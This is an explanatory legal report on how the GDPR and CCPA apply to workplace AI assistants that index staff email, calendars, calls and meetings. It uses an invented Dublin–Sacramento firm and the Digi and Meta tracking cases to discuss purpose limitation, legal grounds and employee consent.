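# Privacy by design for AI systems that read staff email, calendars, calls and meetings: purpose limitation, minimised access and consent under the GDPR and CCPA

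## Workplace AI that reads staff communications, and the laws that apply

Workplace AI assistants read an organisation's email, calendars, phone calls and video meetings, then answer questions about them or carry out office tasks. They use a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text. Some assistants only report information. For example, a manager might ask which customers are unhappy, and the assistant would find and summarise the relevant messages. Others act for an employee by answering email or booking meetings.

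Nearly everything in a mailbox concerns some person, so privacy law applies from the first message an AI system opens. In the EU, that law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. In California, it is the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), passed in 2018 and extended by voters in 2020 through Proposition 24. Other laws are also relevant to these systems, including the EU's AI Act and laws on recording calls. Privacy by design means building the legal limits into the software and its settings rather than relying on staff to remember a written policy.

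The example throughout is an invented firm with annual revenue of $80 million, 400 staff in Dublin and 200 in Sacramento. It buys an assistant that reads staff email, calendars, calls and meetings, then advises managers on who should join which project. Because the managers still choose, the assistant is a decision-support system, meaning software that gives people information, rankings or recommendations for decisions they make themselves.

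### One question, followed through the system

A manager in Dublin types a question: who should join the hospital project that starts in March?

Article 4(1) of the GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Trivial details, opinions and false statements all count. The firm's systems hold plenty of such data. An engineer in Dublin has emailed her team lead to say that she leaves early on Thursdays to take her son to physiotherapy. A ward manager at the hospital has complained, by name, about an engineer in Sacramento. A recruiter has forwarded the CV of an applicant the firm later rejected. The son, the ward manager and the applicant do not work for the firm and probably do not know it has an AI assistant.

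The system first reaches this material through connectors, small programs that log in to the mail server, calendar, phone system and meeting platform and read what is there. Microsoft 365 Copilot, a commercial product, already draws on email, calendar data, documents, chats and meetings, including transcripts made from speech, according to Sanfilippo's *Copilot for Microsoft 365 Architecture*. Software must turn the sound of calls and meetings into text before anyone can search it, and the transcript is a new record of what each speaker said, including the customers on the line. In *Generative AI and the EUDPR* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, explains that an institution that buys speech recognition to transcribe its meetings is processing personal data and must comply in full with Regulation 2018/1725. That regulation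 is the GDPR's close counterpart for EU bodies, with different article numbers but the same basic concepts.

The next step is copying or indexing, which some systems avoid by querying the mail server afresh for each question. Many build an index in advance. They split every message and transcript into passages and store a list of numbers representing the meaning of each one. A search for "hospital experience" can then also find an email about "the clinic rollout". Andrew Connell's *How Microsoft 365 Copilot Works* lists a "semantic index" of this kind among Copilot's components. An index entry points back to a message and its author, so it is personal data, as the message is. It is also another copy, so if the engineer deletes her email about the physiotherapy, the indexed passage disappears only if the vendor has designed the index to remove deleted messages.

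A program called the orchestrator, which sits between the manager and the language model, then searches for passages relevant to the manager's question. It puts the best of them, say thirty, into one text with the question. This process is generally called retrieval, though Microsoft calls it grounding. Copilot searches only what the signed-in user already has permission to open. An assistant that compares 600 employees would need wider access, because a manager cannot ordinarily open colleagues' mailboxes.

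The orchestrator sends the assembled prompt to the language model, which often runs on servers belonging to the vendor or its subcontractor. Details of the engineer's Thursdays and her son's treatment may therefore leave the firm's own systems at this point. The EDPS notes that some systems reuse what users enter as training data, and that models can reproduce personal data they have memorised. Microsoft promises not to train the foundation models behind Copilot on prompts, responses or the organisational data that Copilot looks up, but this promise does not cover other products or vendors.

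An agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools such as mail search or a calendar, repeating the searching and prompting as it goes. Webber's *Managing agents in the age of agentic AI* describes how an agent breaks a goal into subtasks, carries context from one to the next, and recombines information from customer records, directories, session history and the output of other tools. An agent asked about the hospital project might read the project plan, then the calendars of everyone with the right skills, then the mail of those who look free. Each round brings in more people's data, and nobody at the firm chose the exact sequence beforehand.

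The AI system recommends one engineer with hospital experience and advises against another, the one with the Thursday absences, because her availability "looks limited". No one had written this about her. The system inferred it, and both laws cover such inferences. The EDPS counts inferences about people in a system's output as personal data. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* include inferences about a person's preferences and characteristics in "personal information", the CCPA's near-equivalent term.

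Last, the system keeps records. Copilot stores each exchange in the user's chat history, which the user can review and delete. Microsoft also logs Copilot Chat interactions for audit and legal discovery, the search for evidence in a lawsuit. Some assistants also keep notes for use in later conversations. These records now contain the judgement on the engineer's availability and data about the manager, namely what he asked, about whom, and when.

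### Who answers for the data

An organisation's duties under the GDPR depend on its role. The controller decides why and how personal data are used (Article 4(7)), and the processor handles the data on the controller's behalf (Article 4(8)). The firm is the controller because it chose to buy the assistant, picked the four sources and set the task. If the vendor runs the assistant on its own servers and follows the firm's instructions, the vendor is a processor, and Article 28 requires a contract that binds it to those instructions.

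Whether a company is a controller or a processor depends on what it does, regardless of what the contract calls it. The EDPS gives the example of an institution that builds an AI tool for personnel departments and sells it to a second institution, which loads its own staff data and writes its own prompts. The buyer is the controller for that use. The seller has no access to the buyer's system, so it is not a processor for that use and is responsible only for the data it used in development. A vendor that mined the firm's Dublin mailboxes to improve its own product, however, would be pursuing its own purpose and would become a controller for it. The EDPS also points out that the AI Act's terms "provider" and "deployer" do not correspond to these roles.

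California's nearest terms are "business" and "service provider", and its law also relies heavily on the contract between them. Under the statute, as reproduced in Greenberg Traurig's *California Consumer Privacy Act*, the contract must require the service provider to tell the business if it can no longer meet its obligations, and must allow the business to act to stop unauthorised use.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law that would have narrowed the GDPR's definition of personal data in Article 4(1). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states agreed in October 2026 to keep the present definition, and that talks between the EU institutions were waiting for the European Parliament to settle its own position. Until a final text passes, the current definition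 applies.

### The GDPR's principles and the duty to design for them

Article 5 of the GDPR sets out seven principles, and most of the regulation's detailed rules elaborate one or another of them:

- Lawfulness, fairness and transparency, Article 5(1)(a): have a legal ground, treat people fairly and tell them what happens to their data.
- Purpose limitation, 5(1)(b): collect data for stated purposes and do not use them for incompatible ones.
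- Data minimisation, 5(1)(c): hold only data that are adequate, relevant and limited to what the purpose needs.
- Accuracy, 5(1)(d): keep data correct and, where necessary, up to date.
- Storage limitation, 5(1)(e): do not keep data in identifiable form for longer than the purpose needs.
- Integrity and confidentiality, 5(1)(f): protect data against unauthorised access, loss and damage.
- Accountability, 5(2): be able to demonstrate all of the above.

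Article 25 requires organisations to build and configure their systems to follow this list, a duty called data protection by design and by default. *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2020) is the authoritative guidance on it, issued by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators that enforce the GDPR. The guidelines are not law and a court may read the article differently, but the Irish regulator, which would investigate the Dublin office, belongs to the board that adopted them.

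The design half, Article 25(1), obliges the controller to take technical and organisational measures that put the data protection principles into effect. The EDPB reads this as requiring results but no particular technique. Encryption, staff training or a contract clause may be enough, provided the measure works for the processing in question and the controller can show that it does, for instance with error rates or a fall in complaints. When choosing measures, the controller weighs the state of the art, the cost, the nature, scope, context and purpose of the processing, and the risks to people. The controller can use cost to choose between two effective measures, but not to justify having none. Because the state of the art keeps moving, a safeguard that was adequate when bought may become inadequate, and language models change fast enough for that to happen before a single contract ends.

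The Article 25 duty applies from when the controller is deciding how to process the data, a period in which the EDPB expressly includes procurement. The firm therefore has to consider safeguards before it signs a contract, while it can still choose another product. Article 25 does not bind the vendor directly; the firm is responsible for what its vendor does and must secure the necessary features by contract. The EDPB's short guide for businesses, *Data protection by design & by default* (2026), advises them to assess the risks before buying any system and to make the vendor demonstrate how the product allows them to comply. It lists employee records among the high-risk areas to address first. After launch, the firm must keep reviewing the system, including the vendor's part of it.

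Under Article 25(2), a system's default settings must limit processing to the data that each specific purpose requires. This limit covers the amount collected, the extent of the processing, the period of storage and the number of people with access. The EDPB instructs firms that use ready-made software to assess the product and switch off any function that lacks a legal ground or does not fit the intended purpose. If the firm's assistant comes with a feature that scores the mood of every employee's messages, the firm must turn it off before launch, because choosing people for projects does not require it. Asking managers to ignore the scores would not be enough. The connector for phone calls must also stay off unless the firm can show that the assistant needs the calls to advise on projects.

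### Which people and companies each law covers

The GDPR has no revenue threshold. Under Article 3(1), it applies to processing in the context of the activities of an establishment in the EU, such as the Dublin office, regardless of the nationality or home address of the people concerned. If Dublin managers use the assistant to assign people from both offices to projects, the GDPR can also apply to data about engineers in Sacramento.

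California's law has a narrower scope. It covers for-profit companies that do business in the state, determine why and how to process Californians' personal information, and meet at least one of three tests. The California Privacy Protection Agency, which enforces the act, lists these as gross revenue of at least $26.625 million in the preceding calendar year; buying, selling or sharing the personal information of 100,000 or more California residents or households; or earning half of annual revenue from selling or sharing such information. The firm qualifies on its $80 million revenue alone. The law firm Baker Donelson says the test counts global revenue, so it does not matter how little of that comes from California. The threshold was $25 million until the end of 2024, according to Orrick's *California Privacy Protection Agency increases fines and penalties for 2025* (2024). Under section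 1798.199.95(d) of the Civil Code, which CounselStack reproduces, the agency adjusts the threshold in January of every odd-numbered year, so the next change falls on 1 January 2027.

Under the CCPA, a "consumer" is any California resident. The act's exemptions for most information about employees and about contacts at other companies expired on 31 December 2022, so it now covers staff in full. The employment law firm Littler lists job applicants, independent contractors, board members and dependants who receive benefits through the employer among the people now covered. Coverage depends on residence, so an engineer who lives in Sacramento keeps her rights on a work trip to Dublin, while a colleague who lives in Nevada and works remotely has none under the act.

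The agency also classes the contents of email and text messages as sensitive personal information, and a consumer can ask a business to limit its use of that information. The statute makes an exception where the business is the message's intended recipient (section 1798.140(ae)). It is debatable whether this exception covers a work mailbox, where the addressee is usually a colleague.

### The basic contrast

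The GDPR allows a controller to process personal data only if it has one of the six legal grounds in Article 6(1). Consent is one of them, but it is a doubtful ground between employer and employee. The employer must choose its ground before the AI system accesses any staff mailbox, and must stop the processing if that ground no longer applies.

Unlike the GDPR, the CCPA generally lets a business collect and use personal information without first establishing a legal ground. The business must give notice at or before collection, keep its collection and use reasonably necessary and proportionate to purposes that people would expect or have agreed to, and honour their rights to know, correct, delete, limit and opt out. The best-known opt-out, from the sale or sharing of information, does little for the Sacramento staff because the firm has no plan to sell their email. Another opt-out takes effect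 on 1 January 2027 for automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT), the regulations' term for technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisionmaking.

| | GDPR | CCPA |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Controllers and processors of any size | For-profit businesses above set thresholds, and their service providers |
| Whose data | Anyone's, if the processing belongs to the activities of an EU establishment | California residents', including staff and applicants |
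| Starting point | Forbidden without a legal ground (Article 6) | Permitted, subject to notice, proportionality and opt-out rights |
| Duty to design for privacy | General duty (Article 25) | No general duty; rules on proportionality, security and risk assessment |
| Maximum fine | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $2,663 for each ordinary violation |

The two maximum penalties are hard to compare because California's applies per violation, and the number of violations can be large. For a firm of this size, 4% of turnover is only $3.2 million, so the €20 million maximum applies. Breaches of Article 25 carry a lower maximum of €10 million or 2% of turnover. People in Europe can also sue for compensation under Article 82, but Californians can sue under the CCPA only over certain data breaches and must otherwise complain to the authorities.

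The GDPR and the CCPA can both apply to the same message. When an engineer in Sacramento emails a colleague in Dublin about the hospital project, each office's mailboxes hold a copy, and the assistant's index may well store the two together.

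## Purpose limitation: what the data may be used for

Purpose limitation is the GDPR's rule on using personal data for a purpose other than the one it was collected for, and California has its own version. Suppose an engineer has to tell her team lead when she will be away, so she sends an email that mentions her son's physiotherapy. An AI assistant that reads the email to advise on a hospital project is using it for a different purpose.

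### The two halves of Article 5(1)(b)

Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR requires a controller to collect personal data only for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and not to process them further in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, considered both requirements in *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022, "*Digi*"). On the first, it held that a controller must identify its purposes by the time it collects the data and must state them clearly.

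The second half matters when the controller wants to do something new with data it already has. It can go ahead if the person consents to the new purpose, or if an EU or national law of a suitable kind provides for it. Otherwise Article 6(4) tells the controller to decide whether the new purpose is compatible with the old one, taking into account at least five factors:

- any link between the original purpose and the new one;
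- the context of collection, especially the relationship between the people and the controller;
- the nature of the data, in particular whether they include special category data or data about crimes;
- the possible consequences for the people concerned;
- safeguards, such as encryption or replacing names with codes.

If the new purpose is compatible with the original one, the controller can rely on the legal ground it had for collecting the data, according to recital 50, one of the explanatory notes that precede the GDPR's articles. Funta and Kohlenz (2026) describe this as a framework that permits changes of purpose under narrow conditions, rather than a rigid ban. Article 5(1)(b) also treats research and statistics as compatible purposes, subject to safeguards. That does not help an employer who wants staffing advice, because recital 162 excludes from "statistical purposes" any result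 that supports a decision about a particular person.

### How the Court applied the test in *Digi*

Digi is one of Hungary's leading internet and television providers. In April 2018, after a server failure, it copied the data of about a third of its private customers into a new test database, then forgot to delete the copy. In September 2019 an "ethical hacker", someone who breaks into systems to report their weaknesses, got access to data on about 322,000 people and sent Digi a line from the test database as proof. Digi fixed the fault, deleted the database and reported the breach. The Hungarian data protection authority fined it 100 million forints, around €248,000, for keeping the database for nearly 18 months with no purpose. Digi challenged the fine, and the Budapest High Court asked the EU court whether making the copy had itself broken the purpose limitation rule.

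The Court of Justice of the EU held that copying data into a new database is "further processing", whatever the reason for the copy. Digi argued that its copy served the original purpose because it kept subscribers' data accessible while engineers corrected the errors. The authority argued that testing and correcting errors was a separate purpose. The Court treated testing and error correction as the purpose of the copy, and compared it with Digi's purpose in collecting the data, which was to enter into and perform subscription contracts.

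The Court found a specific link between correcting errors in the database and providing the service that customers had paid for, because such errors could disrupt that service. Customers could also expect a provider to fix them. Nothing in the file suggested that the data were sensitive, that the copying had harmed anyone or that safeguards were missing, though the Court left the Budapest court to verify all this. Purpose limitation therefore did not rule out the copy, but Digi had to erase the copied data once it had corrected the errors, even if its failure to do so was an oversight.

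Bird & Bird's *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action*, a law firm's account of the case, describes the five factors as examples and suggests that meeting just one may be enough. That is a generous reading to rely on, because the Court asked for a "specific, logical and sufficiently close link" and also considered expectations, sensitivity, consequences and safeguards.

The firm's assistant starts by copying data, as Digi did. Indexing staff mail is further processing from the first passage indexed, even before a manager types a question. If the firm builds a trial index to compare vendors, it must also delete that index when the trial ends.

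### California's test: what people expect

Section 1798.100(c) of the Civil Code lets a business use personal information only as far as is reasonably necessary and proportionate to achieve the purpose for which it collected the information, or another purpose that it has disclosed and that fits the context of collection. Under section 7002 of the regulations from the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA, 2026), the original purpose must match people's reasonable expectations, which depend on five factors.

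One factor is the relationship between the person and the business. Someone who installs a flashlight app does not expect it to collect their location. Another is the type, nature and amount of information. A person who gives a fingerprint to unlock a phone expects the company to use it only for that. It also matters where the information came from, how the business collected it, and how clearly and prominently the business has told people what it does. The last factor is how obvious it is that other companies are involved. Online shoppers know that a delivery company will see their address, but they may not know about a service provider working in the background.

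For a further purpose, the business assesses how strong the link is between what people expected at the time of collection and what it now proposes. The CPPA's example of a strong link, similar to the one in *Digi*, is using information to repair errors in a service the person requested. Its example of a weak link is a company using files it received for cloud storage to develop unrelated facial recognition.

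A purpose that passes must then pass a proportionality test, based on the minimum information the purpose needs, the possible harm to people, and any safeguards against that harm. Harm and safeguards therefore come in at this later stage in California, whereas they are part of the compatibility test under the GDPR. The agency's example of harm is precise location data that reveal visits to healthcare providers, which a work calendar can also reveal.

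A business needs consent for any purpose that fails this test, and the person can generally withdraw that consent at any time. Under section 7004, a business may not bundle consent to an incompatible use with consent to an expected one, and accepting broad terms of use does not count as consent. The business must also issue a new notice for a new purpose, but notice alone is not enough, because the new use must still satisfy the rest of section 7002.

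### Four uses of one mailbox

Suppose that before the firm bought the assistant, its notices to staff in both offices gave three reasons for holding their email: communication with colleagues and customers, security, and record-keeping. The likely results for four uses of the engineer's mailbox, based on the rules and *Digi*, are below. A court could disagree, especially about staffing.

| Use of the mailbox | GDPR, Article 6(4) | CCPA, section 7002 |
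|---|---|---|
| Answering her own questions about her mail | Compatible, and arguably the original purpose | Within her expectations |
| Advising managers on project staffing | Doubtful for the whole mailbox, arguable for project messages | Arguable for project messages, hard to justify for the whole mailbox |
| Scoring her performance | Probably incompatible | Probably needs her consent |
| Training the vendor's general model | Incompatible | Needs her consent |

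When the engineer asks the assistant what the hospital said about the start date, she is using the mailbox for its intended purpose. Older search tools did the same job less well. Of the California factors, the vendor's involvement is the most likely to cause trouble, because staff may not realise that another company's servers are processing their mail. A clear notice can fix that.

Staffing advice is the difficult case. There is a real link, since the firm employs these people to work on projects and much of their mail is about projects. Staff also expect managers to consider their experience, but they do not expect a system to search every message they have written for signs of it. The engineer's email shows why the other factors count against the firm. She sent it to one team lead for one reason, it includes data about a child's health, and reusing it led the assistant to advise a manager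 against giving her the work. The firm has a much better case if it limits the assistant to project folders, a skills register and the free or busy times in calendars. In California, the existence of a skills register would itself be evidence that the purpose did not require the whole mailbox.

Scoring performance from the same mailbox fails more clearly. Employees know that managers appraise them, so there is some link, but they write email to get work done, not to be graded. A score can affect pay, promotion and dismissal. It would also disadvantage people whose work produces little email.

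Whether the vendor may use staff email for training depends on what it trains and why. If it uses a few of the firm's messages to correct a fault in the firm's own assistant and then deletes them, the case is close to *Digi*. If it uses the mailbox to improve a general model that it sells to others, the case is like the cloud storage and facial recognition example, because the engineer gets nothing she would recognise as the service her email was for. A firm that adapts a model to its own mail falls between these two cases. The EDPS treats such fine-tuning, meaning further training of an existing model on specialised data, as a separate purpose that needs its own assessment.

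Whether the staffing purpose counts as new also depends on when a message was written. For mail that staff write after the firm has announced that purpose, the firm can argue that staffing was one of its purposes at collection, so Article 6(4) does not apply. The firm still needs a legal ground, and the ward manager who writes in from the hospital has not seen the announcement. For mail already on the server, the purpose is new and must pass the Article 6(4) test. California's rules also consider expectations at the time of collection, and a notice in 2026 cannot change what an engineer expected in 2019. The firm could avoid much of the problem by indexing only mail from the date of the notice onwards, but the assistant would then lose the older evidence of who has worked with hospitals.

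### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

In 2026 Meta began using its own employees' work to train AI. *Meta’s Worker Surveillance Tests EU Rules on AI and Labor* (Carolan, 2026) describes software on US employees' work computers that logs mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes and takes periodic screenshots. Meta called the software the Model Capability Initiative and wanted examples of how people use computers so that it could build agents to do everyday office tasks. The tool drew on more than 200 apps and websites, according to Reuters' *Meta tool to track employee mouse clicks on collision course*.

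The list included Gmail. When staff raised concerns, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, replied that it "may be best not to check personal email" on a work computer, according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*. Bosworth told them they could not opt out. Meta promised safeguards for sensitive content and said it would not use the data for performance reviews or any other purpose. In June, after staff protested, Meta let them pause the collection for 30 minutes at a time and allowed some to opt out, according to Tolomia's *Meta is scaling back its employee keystroke-tracking program after worker backlash* (2026).

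Meta had said that the programme covered only US personnel. However, Engadget's *Meta's employee mouse tracking program could reportedly violate EU privacy laws* describes a question-and-answer document in which Meta told staff that the tool would capture the contents of messages they sent or received, wherever the other party was. The Next Web's *Meta’s employee mouse-click tracking tool is collecting EU data* (2026) points out that the training data would therefore include a chat between California and Dublin or an email to a European customer.

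Kleanthi Sardeli, a legal expert at the Vienna privacy group noyb, told the Reuters reporters Paul and Sterling that training a model on the chats was incompatible with the purpose of collection, because Meta had collected them for work communication and to fulfil employment contracts. The five factors mostly support this view. The link between the purposes is weak, the European staff had no say, messages can contain anything, and the agents might one day replace the people who wrote the messages. On safeguards, Paul and Sterling also reported that the captured data could not be looked up or deleted for individuals, although European law requires both.

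Meta told the Irish Data Protection Commission, its lead regulator in the EU, that the tool's "primary purpose" included neither the data of European employees nor the recording of what was on their colleagues' screens. A spokesperson for the regulator relayed this without elaborating, according to NewsX's *Meta collecting employee computer usage data to train AI*. This is a weak reply to noyb, because Article 5(1)(b) applies to every purpose for which a controller uses personal data, primary or not, and Meta would be training on the Dublin engineer's half of the chat as much as on the Californian's.

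The answer may help Meta more in arguing that the GDPR does not apply at all. Article 3(2)(b) extends the regulation to companies outside the EU that monitor the behaviour of people inside it, and Meta could argue that it was monitoring Americans and picked up Europeans' data by accident. According to The Next Web, noyb responds that routinely capturing every email and every chat is not incidental. Meta also has a European headquarters in Dublin, so the regulator could instead rely on the establishment rule in Article 3(1).

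The legal question is different for the Californian staff. Meta told them about the programme when it began, so the data it captured afterwards had a disclosed purpose. It is debatable whether disclosure alone makes an expectation reasonable when staff cannot refuse. Disclosure is one of five factors in section 7002, and two others, the amount of information and the employment relationship, weigh against finding the expectation reasonable.

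None of this has been tested in a ruling. As of 1 June 2026, the Irish regulator had not opened a formal investigation. Meta paused the programme on 22 June for another reason, after finding that anyone at the company had been able to read sensitive employee data, according to The Next Web's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026). Allwork.Space's *Meta pauses employee activity tracking program over data security concerns* (2026) reports that an employee had filed a high-priority incident report. WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* put the exposure at 45,000 data tables, which included private conversations and performance data. Meta said it had no indication that employees had improperly accessed any of it. Meta had promised to use the data only for training, but for a time no technical control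 stopped a manager from using them for something else. There has been no public sign that the programme has restarted.

### The Irish regulator on training with private messages

The *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), published by Ireland's Data Protection Commission on 4 December, reports "clear commitments" from global technology companies not to train models on data that their agents extract from users' private messages. The commitments followed weeks of talks between the regulator and several companies that it supervises for the whole EU, some of which had planned such training. The regulator threatens further action where necessary.

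The Data Protection Commission warns that connecting an agent to email or direct messages exposes some of a person's most private data on an unprecedented scale. This also exposes everyone who writes to that person, and they probably don't know that an agent is reading their messages. The Commission calls training AI on private communications a serious intrusion for users and non-users, and "not compliant with the GDPR". It does not rule out training on special category data, such as health records, but says companies must fully comply with the GDPR. It has commitments on this from several companies, and talks continue.

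For the firm in Dublin, the statement almost settles whether a vendor may train its general model on staff mail, but it leaves two gaps. First, the regulator had in mind individuals who connect an agent to their own accounts, and an employer might argue that a work mailbox is not "private". That argument does not apply to the ward manager or the rejected applicant, who are in the same position as the non-users in the statement. Second, the regulator cited no article of the GDPR. EU governments are discussing a legal ground for AI processing, which noyb's *AI* (2026) criticises for putting company profits above fundamental rights. If the regulator's objection is that companies lack a legal ground, this new ground could weaken it. An objection based on purpose limitation would be stronger, because the Court held in *Digi* that processing must satisfy the Article 5 principles as well as have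 a legal ground.

The statement is about training. The Data Protection Commission did not say it was unlawful for an agent to read email when carrying out a task, and it said it would continue to assess other issues that agents raise.

### Whether a general assistant can have a specified purpose

The four uses of the mailbox are easy to separate on paper. In the product they share one text box. A manager who asks in the morning who should join the hospital project can ask in the afternoon which engineers are slowest to answer email, and the assistant can answer both from the same index. This suggests an argument against general assistants as a class:

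1. A controller must specify its purpose by the time it collects the data.
2. The uses of a general assistant become known only when someone asks it for something.
3. So the data it collects have no specified purpose, and the controller breaches Article 5(1)(b).

The first premise is the Court's holding in *Digi*. In *EU privacy and data protection law applied to AI*, Häuselmann (2024) defends something close to the second for unsupervised machine learning, in which software looks for patterns that nobody has defined in advance. Häuselmann argues that the processing itself then determines the purpose, which may change as the system learns. This also causes difficulty with the legal ground, because a controller that relies on legitimate interests has to weigh its purpose against people's rights, which it cannot do until it knows the purpose.

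But the conclusion follows only if a purpose is the same thing as a use, and ordinary mail search shows that it is not. Nobody knows what an employee will search for next week, yet "letting staff find their own messages" is a specific purpose. The argument succeeds only if any statement broad enough to cover what the assistant does would be too vague to exclude anything. Whether that is true depends on the product and on how the firm sets it up.

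One reply is to set a purpose for each function. The EDPS already asks for a separate purpose at each stage of a system's life. In its example of a translation tool, an institution must define and record a purpose for each of three steps: training a language model on non-personal data, adapting it to EU terminology with publicly available personal data, and running it on users' documents. The EDPS also accepts that a developer may find it hard to name a precise purpose for an open-ended model. The developer should then state the type of model, its expected functions and what it already knows about the context of use. France's regulator, the CNIL, similarly says in its recommendations on AI development that a developer that cannot foresee every application may describe the type of system and its main capabilities.

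Both concessions are for developers, however. The EDPS says a specific purpose is easier to define at deployment than during development, and an employer that installs an assistant is deploying it. The employer knows who its managers are and what it wants them to ask, so it has little excuse for a purpose such as "improving productivity". In a 2013 opinion that the EDPS cites, the EU regulators' former joint body said that a purpose must be detailed enough to show which processing it does and does not cover. "Suggesting staff for a named project on the basis of skills, past projects and availability" meets that standard.

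A second reply is to fix the purpose for each task. The manager supplies the purpose by typing a question, and the firm can judge each question separately. This works best for an assistant that opens nothing until it has a task. It fails for an assistant with a standing index because, under *Digi*, copying the data is itself processing, so the firm needs a purpose when it builds the index, before any manager has asked a question. Even without an index, the engineer wrote her email for her own team's purpose, and each new task has to be compatible with that purpose. Agents add a further problem because they may open a mailbox for reasons the manager never had in mind.

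The argument therefore holds against a common way of installing assistants, in which a firm connects every source, indexes everything and waits to see what people ask, but not against assistants in general. The firm in the example can avoid this problem by defining a few functions and connecting only the sources that each one needs. The manager's question about slow repliers would then fall outside every purpose the firm had specified, but the manager could still get an answer unless the software blocked the question.

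## Legal grounds and employee consent

A firm that has specified its purposes still needs a legal ground under Article 6(1) of the GDPR for each one. Of the six grounds, only consent and legitimate interests could cover an assistant used for project staffing. Vital interests and public tasks have no bearing on staffing, and no law obliges the firm to run an assistant. Performance of the employment contract does not apply either, because the Court of Justice held in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023) that the processing must be objectively indispensable to the contract, and the firm's managers staffed projects before they had an assistant.

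### When an employee's consent is valid

Article 4(11) of the GDPR defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of a person's wishes, made by a statement or a clear affirmative action. Article 7 requires the controller to be able to prove that the person agreed. A request for consent inside a longer document must be in plain language and clearly separate from the rest, so an ordinary clause in an employment contract is not enough. The person may withdraw consent at any time, and doing so must be as easy as giving it.

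Software can meet most of these conditions with a separate switch for each purpose, a short explanation beside it and a log of each employee's choices. It is harder to ensure that consent is freely given. Under recital 42, consent is not free if the person cannot refuse without detriment. An employee depends on her employer for pay, promotion and references, so she may agree because she fears the consequences of refusing. She may fear them even if the employer has made no threat, and a promise not to retaliate helps only if staff believe it.

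The Article 29 Working Party, the EU regulators' joint body until 2018, concluded in *Opinion 2/2017 on data processing at work* that employees are "almost never" in a position to give, refuse or revoke consent freely. It added that leaving a default setting unchanged does not count as consent. The EDPB agreed in *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent*, but made an exception for cases where refusing has no adverse consequences at all. In its example, a film crew wants to shoot in part of an office, and the employer asks the people who sit there for consent and gives anyone who declines an equivalent desk elsewhere during filming.

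Some assistants might fit that exception. For example, the firm might offer each engineer in Dublin a personal assistant that searches her own mail and drafts her replies. The assistant stays off until she turns it on, her manager cannot see whether she has, and nobody else receives its output. If she refuses, she loses only the convenience, so her consent looks about as free as that of the office workers with the film crew.

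Refusing the assistant may later put an employee at a disadvantage. If most of the team starts answering customers twice as fast and the firm raises its targets to match, the engineer who declined will get a worse appraisal. Her colleagues can no longer switch the assistant off without risking the same penalty, so their consent is in doubt too. Whoever sets workloads would have to watch for this as much as the privacy team.

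Engineers cannot freely consent to the staffing assistant, because a manager would notice that an engineer who refused was missing from the recommendations, and that engineer would be unlikely to get the hospital project.

Even freely given consent covers only the person who gives it. The engineer's mailbox also holds data about the ward manager, the rejected applicant and every colleague who has written to her, and she cannot consent on their behalf. If she declines the assistant but her team lead accepts it, the team lead's assistant will still read the team lead's copy of the physiotherapy email.

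So the firm needs another legal ground for everyone else whose data is in the mailbox, and that will nearly always be legitimate interests. Labelling the engineer's switch "consent" can then cause problems, because the EDPB does not allow a controller to fall back on legitimate interests if the consent turns out to be invalid. The firm does better to rely on legitimate interests throughout, offer the switch as a safeguard and label it as one.

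### Legitimate interests, step by step

Article 6(1)(f) permits processing that is necessary for the legitimate interests of the controller or someone else, unless the interests or fundamental rights of the people affected override them. The Court of Justice reads this as three conditions, and a controller must meet all of them.

The interest has to be lawful, and the firm's interest in having people with the right experience on its projects easily meets this requirement. In *Koninklijke Nederlandse Lawn Tennisbond* (2024), where a Dutch tennis association had sold its members' details to a sports retailer and a lottery company, the Court accepted that even a purely commercial interest can qualify.

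The firm will struggle to show that its plan is necessary, meaning that it could not achieve the same aim just as effectively by less intrusive means. The Court suggested that the tennis association could have told its members and asked them first. The firm's less intrusive option is the narrower assistant, limited to project folders, a skills register and free or busy times. A vendor will reply that registers go out of date and email does not. That may be true, but the firm has to demonstrate it, for instance by having managers staff a few past projects from a current register and comparing the result with what the assistant recommends from full mailboxes. Without such evidence, the firm cannot show why it needs the calls.

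Any processing that passes these tests must then be weighed against people's rights. Under Recital 47, this includes considering what people reasonably expect from their relationship with the controller. In *Bărbulescu v Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights considered the case of an employer who had read an engineer's chats with his brother and fiancée on an account meant for customers. The Court held that an employer's instructions cannot reduce private social life at work to zero. It told national courts to consider whether the employee was warned, how far the monitoring went, the employer's reasons, and the consequences for the employee.

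The whole-mailbox assistant does badly by those measures. It reads everything, it has already counted an engineer's family commitments against her, and the ward manager received no warning.

Safeguards can shift the balance. The Working Party recommended leaving personal files and messages out of monitoring, and giving staff private spaces that the employer may open only in exceptional circumstances. It also said that if an employee marks a calendar appointment "private", neither the employer nor colleagues should see its contents. A connector can follow that rule if somebody configures it to. However, the guidelines that the EDPB issued for consultation in 2024 do not count measures that the GDPR already requires. Encrypting the index therefore would not shift the balance in the firm's favour, but giving staff an unconditional opt-out might.

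The narrower staffing assistant has a good case under all three conditions. One that indexes whole mailboxes probably fails the necessity condition. The personal assistant is easier to justify than either, because its output goes to someone who could already read the mail. These are predictions, and the regulators' main guidance on the workplace was issued before the GDPR began to apply. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, has called on the EDPB to update it and explain when employers can rely on legitimate interests.

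### Special category data in ordinary email

Article 9(1) forbids processing data that reveal health, religion, union membership, political opinions, sexual orientation and a few similar matters, unless an exception in Article 9(2) applies. Legitimate interests are not among the exceptions, so a firm that passes all three steps above can still be in breach.

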